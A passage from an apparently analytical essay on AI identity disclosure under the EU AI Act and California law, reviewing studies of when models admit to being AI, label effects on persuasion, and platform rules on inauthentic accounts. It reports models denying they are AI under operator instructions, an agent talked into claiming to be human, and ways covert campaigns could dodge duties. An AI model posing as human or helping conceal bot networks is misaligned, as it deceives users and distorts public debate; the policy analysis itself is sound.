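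The duty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so it avoids the problem of true claims from a fake speaker, which weakens California's law. For example, the invented nurse's post about her hospital's night clinic is text on public health and politics, whether or not the post is true.

The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that uses AI to draft an article, has an editor check it and publishes it under its own name does not have to label it. The Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check is not enough, and neither is the kind of quick approval that might have satisfied California's AB 410. If an AI rewrites the text after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

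Editorial responsibility is an even bigger problem for a covert operator, because the Commission wants the responsible person or organization to make their identity and contact details easy to find. A campaign that did this for its invented nurses would reveal who was behind them.

The nurse's portrait may fall under a separate duty in Article 50(4), which requires deployers to label deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing" persons, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, and it lists realistic AI-generated personas among its examples. On that reading, a generated profile picture is a deepfake even though nobody has that face, and human review does not remove the duty to label it. Courts may find that this stretches the word "existing" too far,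 since the person shown does not exist.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives companies a recognized way to comply with the marking and labelling duties. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to policies for human review or editorial control before publication. Authorities will mostly check whether signatories follow the code and may treat its measures as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

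About 190 organizations had signed the EU's transparency code for AI-generated content by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That suggests known companies intend to comply, although signing does not guarantee compliance. The code does not cover the duty in Article 50(1). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, leaves providers to work out how their chatbots and agents should disclose that they are AI.

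### What falls outside

The most useful exclusion for a careful operator covers messages that a person reviews and sends. Article 50(1) requires direct interaction, so it does not apply when a customer-service worker uses AI to draft replies and sends them herself. The European Commission warns that the possibility of human review is not enough to remove the duty. The person must have properly reviewed the message and be the main party to the conversation. The deployer's labelling duty may still apply to a public post about politics, but neither duty applies to a private message to a voter. A volunteer could therefore send hundreds of persuasive AI-written messages a day without disclosing that AI wrote them, as long as she really reads them.

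People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer's duties. This exclusion can cover someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. It ends when the person regularly makes money from the activity or acts on behalf of an organization, so a campaign cannot avoid these duties by having its volunteers post from home. The provider of the AI tool keeps its own duties no matter who uses it.

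The Act also excludes AI systems specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human, which would be pointless if the AI disclosed itself. The exclusion might cover an experiment like the University of Zurich's, which put undisclosed AI comments into a Reddit forum, but it isn't clear whether a commercial model that researchers have merely instructed to play a role counts as "specifically developed" for research. Ethics rules and data protection law apply either way.

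Platforms that only host AI content are neither providers nor deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help users detect AI, but Article 50 does not require them to. California's legislators also dropped the platforms' duties, so neither disclosure law requires anyone to look for undisclosed accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate.

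Article 50 leaves a similar gap for open-weight models. Releasing a complete AI system for free does not exempt its provider from the article. But someone who releases only a component, such as a model, has no duty under it, because a model is not a system. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into an agent, and in a covert network that is the person trying to deceive.

By contrast, operators can hardly avoid the duty on paper by being based outside the EU. A provider outside the EU has to comply if people in the EU use its system's output, and a deployer has to comply if it foresees that its content will spread there. The Commission makes an exception for content that reaches people in the EU through channels the operator could neither foresee nor control. That exception would not cover a network that writes posts in Polish about a Polish election.

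### Who is the provider of an invented nurse?

If the shop with the chatbot called "Emma" subscribes to a chatbot service, the company that supplies the service is the provider and has to build in the notice. The shop is a deployer and has no duty under Article 50(1). If the shop developed Emma itself, it is the provider. It may also become one by modifying a bought system and putting it into service under its own name. The Commission mentions new training data as such a modification, but it doesn't say whether changing the name and deleting the greeting would be enough. Emma's product descriptions need no public-interest label unless they make claims about matters such as health or safety.

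Suppose first that the campaign uses a finished agent product. The provider must design the product to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for, so the campaign would have to prompt the agent not to do this or find another way around it. Bypassing the disclosure would not breach Article 50(1), which binds only providers, although it might breach the product's terms of use. But the campaign would breach Article 50(4) by publishing AI-written text on political matters without a label.

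A more capable campaign would build its own agent from an open-weight model. The European Commission treats an organization as a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. The campaign would then be both provider and deployer. It would have to make its nurses disclose that they are AI, and it would have to both mark and label their posts. On paper, these are the strongest rules against the campaign in California or the EU, because an enforcer would not have to prove intent to deceive.

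The words "under its own name" in the definition of a provider fit a company selling a product, but a covert campaign avoids putting its name on anything. Read literally, the definition would let an operator escape a provider's duties by hiding, which Article 50 is meant to prevent. No court has yet had to resolve this, but one would probably avoid the literal reading, for example by treating the name as whatever identifies the organization that controls the system.

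The campaign can avoid the duties more simply by hiring an agency. Under the guidelines, a client that commissions work without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. If the campaign asks for "grassroots support online" and deliberately does not ask how the agency will produce it, the duties fall on the agency. Investigators would first have to find the agency, and would then need internal messages to show that the campaign knew about the AI use.

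The foreign network is in the same legal position as a campaign that builds its own agent. All the duties apply to it, but it is unlikely to fulfill any of them, and a European authority has little means of penalizing it.

Read strictly, the Act oddly puts a heavier duty on the resident who uses an agent to argue against a zoning plan if she builds the agent herself. If she uses a commercial agent, she doesn't have to label it, because she is a private person, but its provider has to make it tell the other residents that it is an AI acting for her. This seems about right, since her neighbors would learn what they are reading and she would have no paperwork. If she builds her own agent, however, a strict reading makes her a provider, so she has to make it disclose that it is an AI. The private-use exclusion doesn't help her because it covers only the duties of deployers. The Commission's examples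 of those who build systems for their own use are all organizations, and it is hard to imagine an authority pursuing a hobbyist, but the text does not exempt her.

### Fines, authorities and the first four months

A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two is the maximum, so a shop with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider the gravity of the breach, whether it was intentional and how far the offender cooperated.

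These fines are large enough to make a legal department careful, but the chance of being caught matters more to a covert operator. If that chance is one in sixty, as in the invented example earlier of a humanlike network, the maximum fine of €15 million amounts to an expected €250,000. A first fine would probably be well below the maximum.

Unlike California, the EU has named its enforcers, mainly national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. It would therefore supervise a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, while a national authority would handle the campaign's home-made agent. Authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain,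 even if they haven't lost money.

Product inspection suits the shop's supplier, which has an address, a product and documents to hand over. An inspector can open the chatbot and see whether the notice appears. For the campaign's fake nurses, authorities have no product to inspect until someone connects the accounts to an operator, and Article 50 gives them no special means of doing that. Readers who believe the nurses are real people won't complain either.

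Some countries were also late in setting up enforcement. Four days after Article 50 began to apply, Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor and Danes had nowhere to complain, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). No news outlet seems to have reported an Article 50 complaint or decision by early December, but four months is too short to conclude much from this, since an authority has to open a case and hear the company before deciding. The marking duty began only on December 2, 2026 for generative systems on the market before August 2.

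## Whether AI agents admit to being AI

A reader who suspects that an account is a bot can ask it. The Commission's guidelines call for a truthful answer, and California's AB 410 would have required one. Whether an agent answers truthfully depends on how the developer trained the model, what instructions the operator added, and what software sits between the model and the reader. Most models researchers have tested say they are AI when they have no other role to play, but they nearly always hide it when an operator tells them to.

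### Where the answer comes from

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who would answer yes if asked "Are you human?" Developers therefore have to train the models to answer differently. Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of principles and OpenAI keeps a detailed specification, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such rules.

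Training gives the model a tendency to admit that it is AI, but an operator's instructions can override that tendency. A company that builds on someone else's model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see. A shop's prompt might say that the model is Emma, who is cheerful and knows a lot about boots. That prompt doesn't forbid the model to say it is AI, but it works against the training because Emma sounds like a person.

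Ordinary software then delivers the model's words to the reader. A chat window can show an "AI assistant" label whatever the model writes. On a social network, the operator's own program collects replies, passes them to the model and posts the results. That program can just as easily skip every reply that asks about bots, so readers may not learn that an account is automated even if the model would admit it.

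### What models say when someone asks

In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested six models in text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and EVI, from the voice company Hume. They asked each model whether it was an AI in 20 different wordings, such as "Am I talking to a computer program right now?". Some system prompts made the model a plain assistant. Others gave it a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, or added an order to stay in character or never to say that it was AI. Only a clear acknowledgement counted as disclosure, so a model that dodged the question failed.

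As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though EVI did so much less often. Giving them a character pushed most of them below 50%, and longer character descriptions generally lowered the rate further. When instructed to hide that it was AI, each model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of its text answers. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and EVI spoken questions, using six synthetic voices. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI showed no consistent difference.

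Commercial models from the largest companies did no better in a study of romance scams, in which a scammer builds an online relationship before asking for money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 a human persona and instructions not to reveal that they were AI. The researchers asked each model five plain questions, 20 times each. In one of the questions, the person asking said they were uncomfortable talking to an AI pretending to be human. No model admitted to being AI in any of the 300 answers.

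The researchers also had an agent with such a persona chat for a week with 22 people who believed that they were talking to a human. One participant grew suspicious and asked whether he was using AI to write his answers. The agent replied that he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. (Of course, these were mostly university people who had agreed to take part in a study, so they may have had little reason to press the point.)

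That experiment shows that an instruction can completely stop a model from disclosing that it is AI, but it used only one style of persona and models that are now old. Gausen and Sarenne Wallbridge led a larger test of newer models, *RealityTest*, published in June 2026. They collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries and five languages, then put the direct ones to 17 text models and six speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about whether to disclose that it was AI.

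In text, the rate at which models admitted to being AI ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 30%. When models didn't admit it, they claimed to be human more often than they evaded the question. GPT-4o scored 13% and GPT-5.1 scored 86%, so OpenAI evidently changed something between the two. The researchers attribute such differences to training decisions.

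How often models disclosed also depended on the setting, from 72% of cases when they were collecting information and 40% when they were handling customer service to 28% on social media, 23% in financial scams and 17% in dating. The models gave false answers most often in the settings where people have the most to lose from them.

The researchers then varied the instructions given to the three best text models and the three best speech models. With no role, these models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of answers, and with a role in 52% to 78%. A single sentence telling them never to say they were AI cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 90% to less than 5%. So the newer models are better at disclosing by default, but an operator who wants to deceive can switch that off almost as easily as before. The companies have released even newer models since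 June, and those might resist such instructions better.

*RealityTest* contradicts the earlier study on speech. All four models tested in both speech and text disclosed that they were AI less often in speech, by 1 to 10 percentage points. But the spoken and written questions weren't the same, so it is hard to know whether speech itself caused the difference.

### Most people don't ask outright

All these tests assume that someone asks the agent whether it is an AI. The *RealityTest* participants were trying to find out whether they were talking to an AI, yet only 31% of their messages asked directly. About 18% asked about the other party's life or background, 11% asked for something like a video call, and 3% tried tricks known to trip up AI. The remaining 37% didn't probe at all. People asked directly least often in dating and scam scenarios. The researchers suspect that people on dating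 sites are afraid of offending a real match.

Most of these people would not have learned that they were talking to an AI even if the model had always told the truth when asked outright, but only then. Gausen and colleagues accept this limitation. Under their proposal, a model must disclose when someone asks whether it is human, but it may stay in character when someone asks what its childhood was like. The rule protects games and AI companions, where the user has chosen the fiction. It would also let an AI posing as a nurse invent a childhood when a stranger asks about it as a tactful way of finding out whether the nurse is human.

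Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models professional identities and asked indirect questions about their expertise, beginning with how they had acquired their knowledge. With no professional role, the models mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. As a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, classical musician or small business owner, they did so in 36.2%. Models told they were a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience acknowledged being AI in only 3.8% of first answers, and some described a medical school and a surgical residency. The campaign's night nurse, with her twenty years on the ward, is a similar character, and a model could lie about her background without being told to.

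The wording of a model's instructions affected how often it disclosed being an AI much more than its size, which was a poor predictor. Telling the neurosurgeon persona to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, whereas a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A shop that doesn't want Emma to mislead anyone could add the more specific instruction, but judging by these results, it would still need a label.

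### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes the instruction "Do not lie". This is a default that developers and users can lift with an explicit instruction, though a role that merely implies a human speaker is not supposed to be enough. It ranks well below the rules that nobody outside the company can override, which mostly concern serious harm.

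One of OpenAI's examples is a bot called Fred, whose developer doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", which conceals the model but still discloses that Fred is a bot. The rule's wording, though, would also let a developer explicitly order a bot to claim to be human. Other rules might prevent this, since OpenAI also promises not to let its models be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It is unclear how a model should weigh that promise against a developer's order to pose as a voter.

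OpenAI leaves much of the problem to its usage policies, which bind customers. It warns that misleading others with a model's output may violate those policies, and says the model should comply with requests without "trying to police the truth". That makes some sense, because a model can't distinguish a request for a novelist's dialogue from one for a fake voter's comments. But GPT-4o's denials in the romance-scam test may then have been roughly what OpenAI's rules call for, and any remedy depends on OpenAI catching the customer.

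Anthropic's rule is stricter. The constitution it published in January 2026 tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.6's score of under 5% is a failure of training. OpenAI concedes a similar gap, saying its released models "do not yet fully reflect" its specification.

AI companies also have trouble noticing such customers. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 romance-scam conversations that a model had generated and experts had partly checked. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them, and Meta's and Google's each flagged 2% or fewer. Every flag was a mistake, including one that labeled an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. The tools are designed to detect abuse or obvious fraud, but the early months of a romance scam consist of friendly chat. They would have even less to detect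 if a campaign's invented nurse were politely discussing night clinics.

### Building disclosure in

Gausen and colleagues first tried the cheapest fix, which was to add an instruction to always disclose when asked. Models that also had an order to hide it still disclosed less than 25% of the time, and often never. They went on to recommend four deeper changes:

- A developer can reward honest answers about identity during training, although the model may learn to recite "As an AI" where nobody wants it.
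- A developer can write the duty into the principles against which the model critiques its own answers. That makes the policy easy to read and edit, but principles can conflict and miss unusual cases.
- Adversarial training exposes the model to instructions that try to suppress disclosure, so that it learns to treat style and expertise as adjustable and disclosure as fixed.
- An output filter, which is separate software, can spot a question about identity and correct or block an evasive reply. A developer can update it without retraining the model, but people can trick it or take it out.

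Of the four methods, adversarial training most directly addresses operators who forbid disclosure. Developers already use all four against other kinds of misuse, so the poor scores probably reflect developers' priorities more than technical limits. The researchers recommended these methods without testing them, so it is not known whether any would hold up against a determined operator.

They also considered a universal "safe phrase" that would make any AI identify itself, but decided against it. People would have to know the phrase, it might protect speakers of other languages less, and an operator would know exactly which words to train the model to ignore.

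### What a duty on the maker can reach

Requiring makers to build honest answers into a model works only as long as they control it. Gausen and colleagues argue that honesty built into the model is the only form of transparency that deployers cannot remove on their own. Their own results show that this isn't true yet, because a one-sentence instruction removes it. It could become true of models that makers run on their own servers, where customers can change the instructions but not the training.

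It is hard to see how open-weight models could be made to admit reliably to being AI. An operator has the whole model, so they can retrain it to claim to be human and delete any filter, since it runs on their own computer. They can also pick a model that rarely discloses. Mistral Large, which is open-weight, had its 8% disclosure rate without anyone asking it to hide anything. For now, a covert operator gains little by switching, because the commercial models will deny being AI too. If the companies fixed their models, the campaign and the foreign network would have a reason to move to open-weight ones. Switching would take them some effort, which Gausen and colleagues count as a benefit.

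The duty has more force against a company that sells a finished agent, because that company chooses the model, writes the fixed part of the instructions and decides which settings customers can change. It can prevent customers from changing the label and the filter, and it could also attach a verifiable identifier to each agent.

Users can override an AI agent's disclosure instructions if the seller doesn't lock them down. In 2024, the magazine WIRED tested a phone agent sold by Bland AI in a mock call for a dermatology office, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The agent had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but the testers easily talked it into claiming to be human, and it assured them that the patient "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent".

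California and the EU would hold different parties responsible for that call. As introduced, AB 410 required the bot to answer truthfully, although a bot can't be fined. The committee's amendments moved that duty to the person using the bot, so the dermatology office would probably have been liable. In the EU, Bland AI would be responsible as the provider, and unlike the office, it can fix the product for all its customers at once.

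To check whether such a product answers honestly, an inspector can give the agent a human name and a job, tell it to keep quiet about being AI, and then ask whether it is AI. The inspector should phrase the question in many ways, because in *RealityTest* phrasing explained more of the variation in text than the choice of model did (26% against 18%). Testing the agent as a plain assistant would prove little, since nearly every model passes that test. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a pass, because even Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model in the study, failed to disclose that it was AI in about one answer in thirteen without being told to hide it.

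## What disclosure changes for the people who see it

An agent can disclose that it is an AI by saying so or by carrying a label. Whether this helps people depends on what disclosure is for. It might make the AI less persuasive, if people discount arguments they know a machine wrote. It might let people choose whom they talk to, so that someone who wants to discuss politics only with humans can do so. Or it might keep counts of public opinion accurate, so that a town council doesn't mistake two hundred agents for two hundred residents. Researchers have tested the effect on persuasion many times, on choice much less, and on counts hardly at all.

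### Labels and persuasion

Labeling a written argument as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four low-profile policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the effect differed by only about 0.1 points between the AI label and no label. Messages labeled as AI-written moved support about one point less than those labeled as human-written. That difference could be chance, but a difference of almost three points can't be ruled out.

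The label mattered just as little in live group discussion. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, put a bot called Alex into ten-minute chats in which four or five people discussed whether healthcare should use AI. Three times per chat, the bot checked the conversation against a prepared list and raised an argument that nobody had mentioned. The two experiments had 1,786 and 2,611 participants, and the second varied whether Alex's name included the word "AI". Groups without the bot averaged 15.4 distinct arguments. Groups with Alex as an ordinary participant averaged 16.2 without the AI label and 16.4 with it, and groups with Alex as moderator averaged 17.4 without it and 16.6 with it. The label made no statistically significant difference in either role. An organizer who wants a bot to broaden a discussion therefore has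 little reason to pass it off as a person, though the result might differ for a bot that argues for one side, which Alex did not.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the kind of notice that Article 50 requires, in the week before the rule took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with a persuasive bot that presented itself as outreach from a campaign. The bot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The experiment is therefore a fair test of labels on an obvious chatbot, but it can't show how a label would change the persuasiveness of a humanlike agent.

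The useful comparison for the campaign's invented nurse is between readers who think they are talking to a person and readers who know they aren't. Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs come close to making this comparison, and their results conflict. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert", and the label made no significant difference. However, only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI.

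In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) deceived people more firmly, telling some participants that they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They excluded the 87 who doubted this, leaving about 550 people, including a comparison group. The chatbot reduced confidence in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory by about 13 points when people thought it was human, but by only 7 when it was labeled as AI. People who saw the AI label also considered their partner less neutral. Excluding the doubters could have made the human label look more effective than it was, although the doubters had started with similar beliefs to everyone else. Ballot and colleagues suspect that health is more personal than most conspiracy topics and that the public has grown warier of AI.

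So a label may reduce a humanlike agent's influence by up to half, or by almost nothing. The loss is probably larger for personas than for the messages tested in these experiments. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages relied on facts, which persuade regardless of who wrote them, and that labels could matter more when an AI imitates a human appeal. For example, "I have worked nights there for twenty years" is no longer evidence once it is labeled as AI-written.

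People can also trust a text less and still be persuaded by it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a 2025 experiment with a representative sample of 3,861 British adults, a label made an article seem less accurate and less interesting without changing support for the policy it discussed. Labels have a larger effect on images, because a picture is evidence only if someone really took it, while a reader can weigh an argument without knowing who made it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduced belief in a post's central claim by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations, a modest effect.

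### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label together with the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This cut the shift in opinion by about half, to 6.3 points. These participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. They saw the position, the method and the order to conceal all at once, so it isn't clear which made them wary.

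Other warnings have had mixed results. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less after they were warned that it was politically biased. But in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026; 2,610 participants), a warning that the AI tends to flatter its users lowered their trust in it but hardly changed its influence on them. People may need to know what a bot is meant to get from them before they resist it.

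Article 50 doesn't require anyone to reveal a bot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, under which advertisers must name their sponsors. They concede that such a disclosure relies on the operator to write it truthfully.

A hidden aim doesn't necessarily make an AI persuasive, however. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in an imagined vote. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period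 and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, even though people recognized that the bot was trying to persuade them.

The covert version had few chances to persuade users. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, usually in passing, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features that steered people towards economic topics. But the lack of chances is only part of the explanation, because users whose habits gave the bot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded.

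This is more reassuring about an AI company that might secretly tilt its own product than about covert accounts. Everyone in the experiment knew they were using a chatbot, and only its aim was secret. A fake nurse account instead hides that it is a bot. Without waiting for an opening, it can join a thread about its supposed hospital and argue at full length, much as the openly persuasive bot did. The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI comments on Reddit were closer to that situation.

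### Choosing whom to talk to

Most persuasion experiments can't show whether people would rather avoid an AI, because researchers pay participants to read or chat. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) criticize the field for this in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, and their own chatbot experiment has the same problem, since participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. In ordinary life, people who see the label can leave, so a label could greatly reduce how many people a campaign reaches even if it has no effect on those who stay.

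There is some evidence that people act on disclosure. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) selected 2,442 Reddit posts and comments and gave most of the people who wrote them a small symbolic award with a friendly message. The award came either from an account that looked human or from one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to the apparent human. Otherwise, the awards barely changed how people behaved, whichever account sent them.

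Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which almost 700 people saw identical posts with different labels. When the label attributed a post entirely to AI, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower for posts meant to create a personal connection and about 27 points lower for informative posts. People seem to care most about who is speaking when they expect a person, which is also when a persona is most useful to a campaign.

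According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to opposing political arguments when they thought an AI was making them, so an AI label could make a message more persuasive to some readers. If a disclosure rule is meant to let people choose, it hasn't failed when some of them choose the AI.

People who learn only afterward what they were dealing with have lost the choice of whether to engage, and they resent it. In the Copenhagen experiments, revealing that a post was fully AI-generated only after people had seen it did not soften their reaction. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers told people that an AI agent they had just consulted had a hidden incentive. Among 250 participants who had used the agent without a tool for spotting manipulation, the average accuracy rating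 of its advice then fell from about 4.9 to 3.9, and their intention to rely on it from about 4.2 to 3.6. Their trust in AI in general also fell.

Those participants knew they were talking to an AI, so they had only been wrong about its motives. Someone who learns that the nurse she has been confiding in is a program might react more strongly. She might also start to doubt the real nurses in the same forum, which would be worse than distrusting AI. None of these experiments measured this effect.

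### Counting opinions

A council can reasonably be swayed by an AI's good argument against a zoning plan, but it shouldn't count the AI as another resident. The finding that labels barely reduce persuasion is therefore no objection to labels here. Even if they changed no reader's mind, they could help a clerk separate AIs' letters from residents' letters.

Ordinary readers count opinions too, less formally, when they look at a thread and conclude that everyone opposes the plan. It is unclear whether labels would stop them from counting agents as part of the crowd. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews earlier research on whether people conform to groups of machines and finds the evidence mixed. The wish to fit in is generally weaker with machines than with people, but it can grow as robots look or act more human. In one study, people treated several AIs as mere tools and didn't take their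 agreement as a sign that the AIs were right. This suggests that two hundred labelled agents would sway a thread less than two hundred personas, but testing this directly would require both kinds of account in the same discussion.

The ArgumentBot experiments offer weak evidence that an AI label affects how people judge a discussion. When the bot, Alex, took part as a labelled AI, people rated the discussion as significantly less representative of different views and groups than people in groups without a bot did. When Alex took part without the label, the drop was about half as large and could have been chance. Perhaps some people noticed that the labelled Alex represented nobody. But the difference may be noise, because when the bot acted as moderator, it lowered the ratings by about the same amount with and without the label.

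Labels can also lead a council to miscount opinions. If forty residents each send a letter through an openly labelled agent, the labels show that AI wrote the letters, but not that forty real people wanted them sent. A council that discarded labelled letters would ignore those residents and still count each of the campaign's unlabelled nurses. To count opinions properly, it would need to know how many different people were behind the letters.

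### When labels are everywhere

A common objection is that people will stop noticing labels once most content carries one. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, cites Meta's own figure that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Engagement is a weak measure of attention, since people can read a label without clicking on it. Wessel thinks many platforms deliberately make their labels easy to miss, so the low figure may be due more to design than to fatigue.

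Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a conspicuous label, and 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. But 29.5% of the people who saw no label also reported seeing one, so some of that recall was probably guesswork. Each person took part only once, and the researchers warn that even their more effective disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. Testing that would require exposing people to disclosures for months.

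*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", the closest thing to a test of label saturation. People penalize AI-written text when they believe they are reading a mix of AI and human writing. If every text carried a label, the label would no longer distinguish one text from another, and the penalty might disappear. Readers would then have lost a basis for choosing, but a council could still use the labels to sort its mail, because software can read them without fatigue.

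The opposite worry is that labelling only some AI content makes everything without a label look human. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which had AI-made or AI-altered images. Two-thirds of the participants saw labels on three of those six. The labels reduced belief that the pictured events were real by about 0.27 standard deviations for the labelled images, and raised it by 0.057, about a fifth as much, for the unlabelled ones.

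That increase would be harmless, even welcome, if it applied only to genuine photographs. It was larger for genuine photographs than for unlabelled AI images, where it could have been chance, but the sample was too small to show whether the two really differed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports only limited evidence of the effect. The effect is probably real but small, at least for images.

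Labels also have to overcome people's own guesses about what is AI-generated. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. A person with an unlabeled account can't rely on the missing label to prove that they are human.

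These experiments did not test unlabelled accounts, which might gain more than single images because they can build trust over months. Still, the results for images suggest that a covert operator gains much less from other people's labels than from leaving off its own. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, passing as human increased persuasion by about 0.30 standard deviations, roughly five times the boost that Pawelczyk and colleagues found for unlabelled images. The two figures measure different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

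## Platform rules against inauthentic accounts

Neither California's law nor Article 50 requires anyone to look for undisclosed accounts, so that work falls mostly to the platforms. Their terms ban various kinds of fake accounts and apply to everyone who signs up, wherever they live. The best-known of these rules, Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), is stricter in some ways than most people assume and narrower in others.

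### What counts as CIB

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, treats CIB as the severe form of inauthentic behavior. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* defines the broader offense as complex deception by "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals". Assets include accounts, pages and groups. The network must aim to deceive Meta or its users, or to evade enforcement. Inauthentic behavior becomes CIB when it is particularly sophisticated, false identities are central to it, and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or to appear authentic. If the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta calls it foreign interference.

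The definition doesn't mention AI, and Meta applies it regardless of content or ideology. People posting under false names can break the rule just as AI agents can. It also doesn't matter whether the posts are true, so the campaign couldn't defend its invented nurse on that ground, though the argument might work under California's law.

Meta has to show that the same people control the accounts. This requires less than attribution, since investigators can establish that two hundred accounts belong together without learning who owns them. But humanlike agents make this the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, because their posts needn't resemble each other.

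Meta used to define coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) more narrowly. In 2020, Gleicher, Meta's head of security policy, explained in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that CIB typically aims to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, whereas ordinary inauthentic behavior mostly boosts the reach of content, often for money. A later version of the rule made manipulating public debate an explicit condition. Meta has since dropped that condition, so a sophisticated network of fake doctors selling a miracle cure could now qualify. Meta's security page still gives the old definition, which makes it harder to compare its cases over time.

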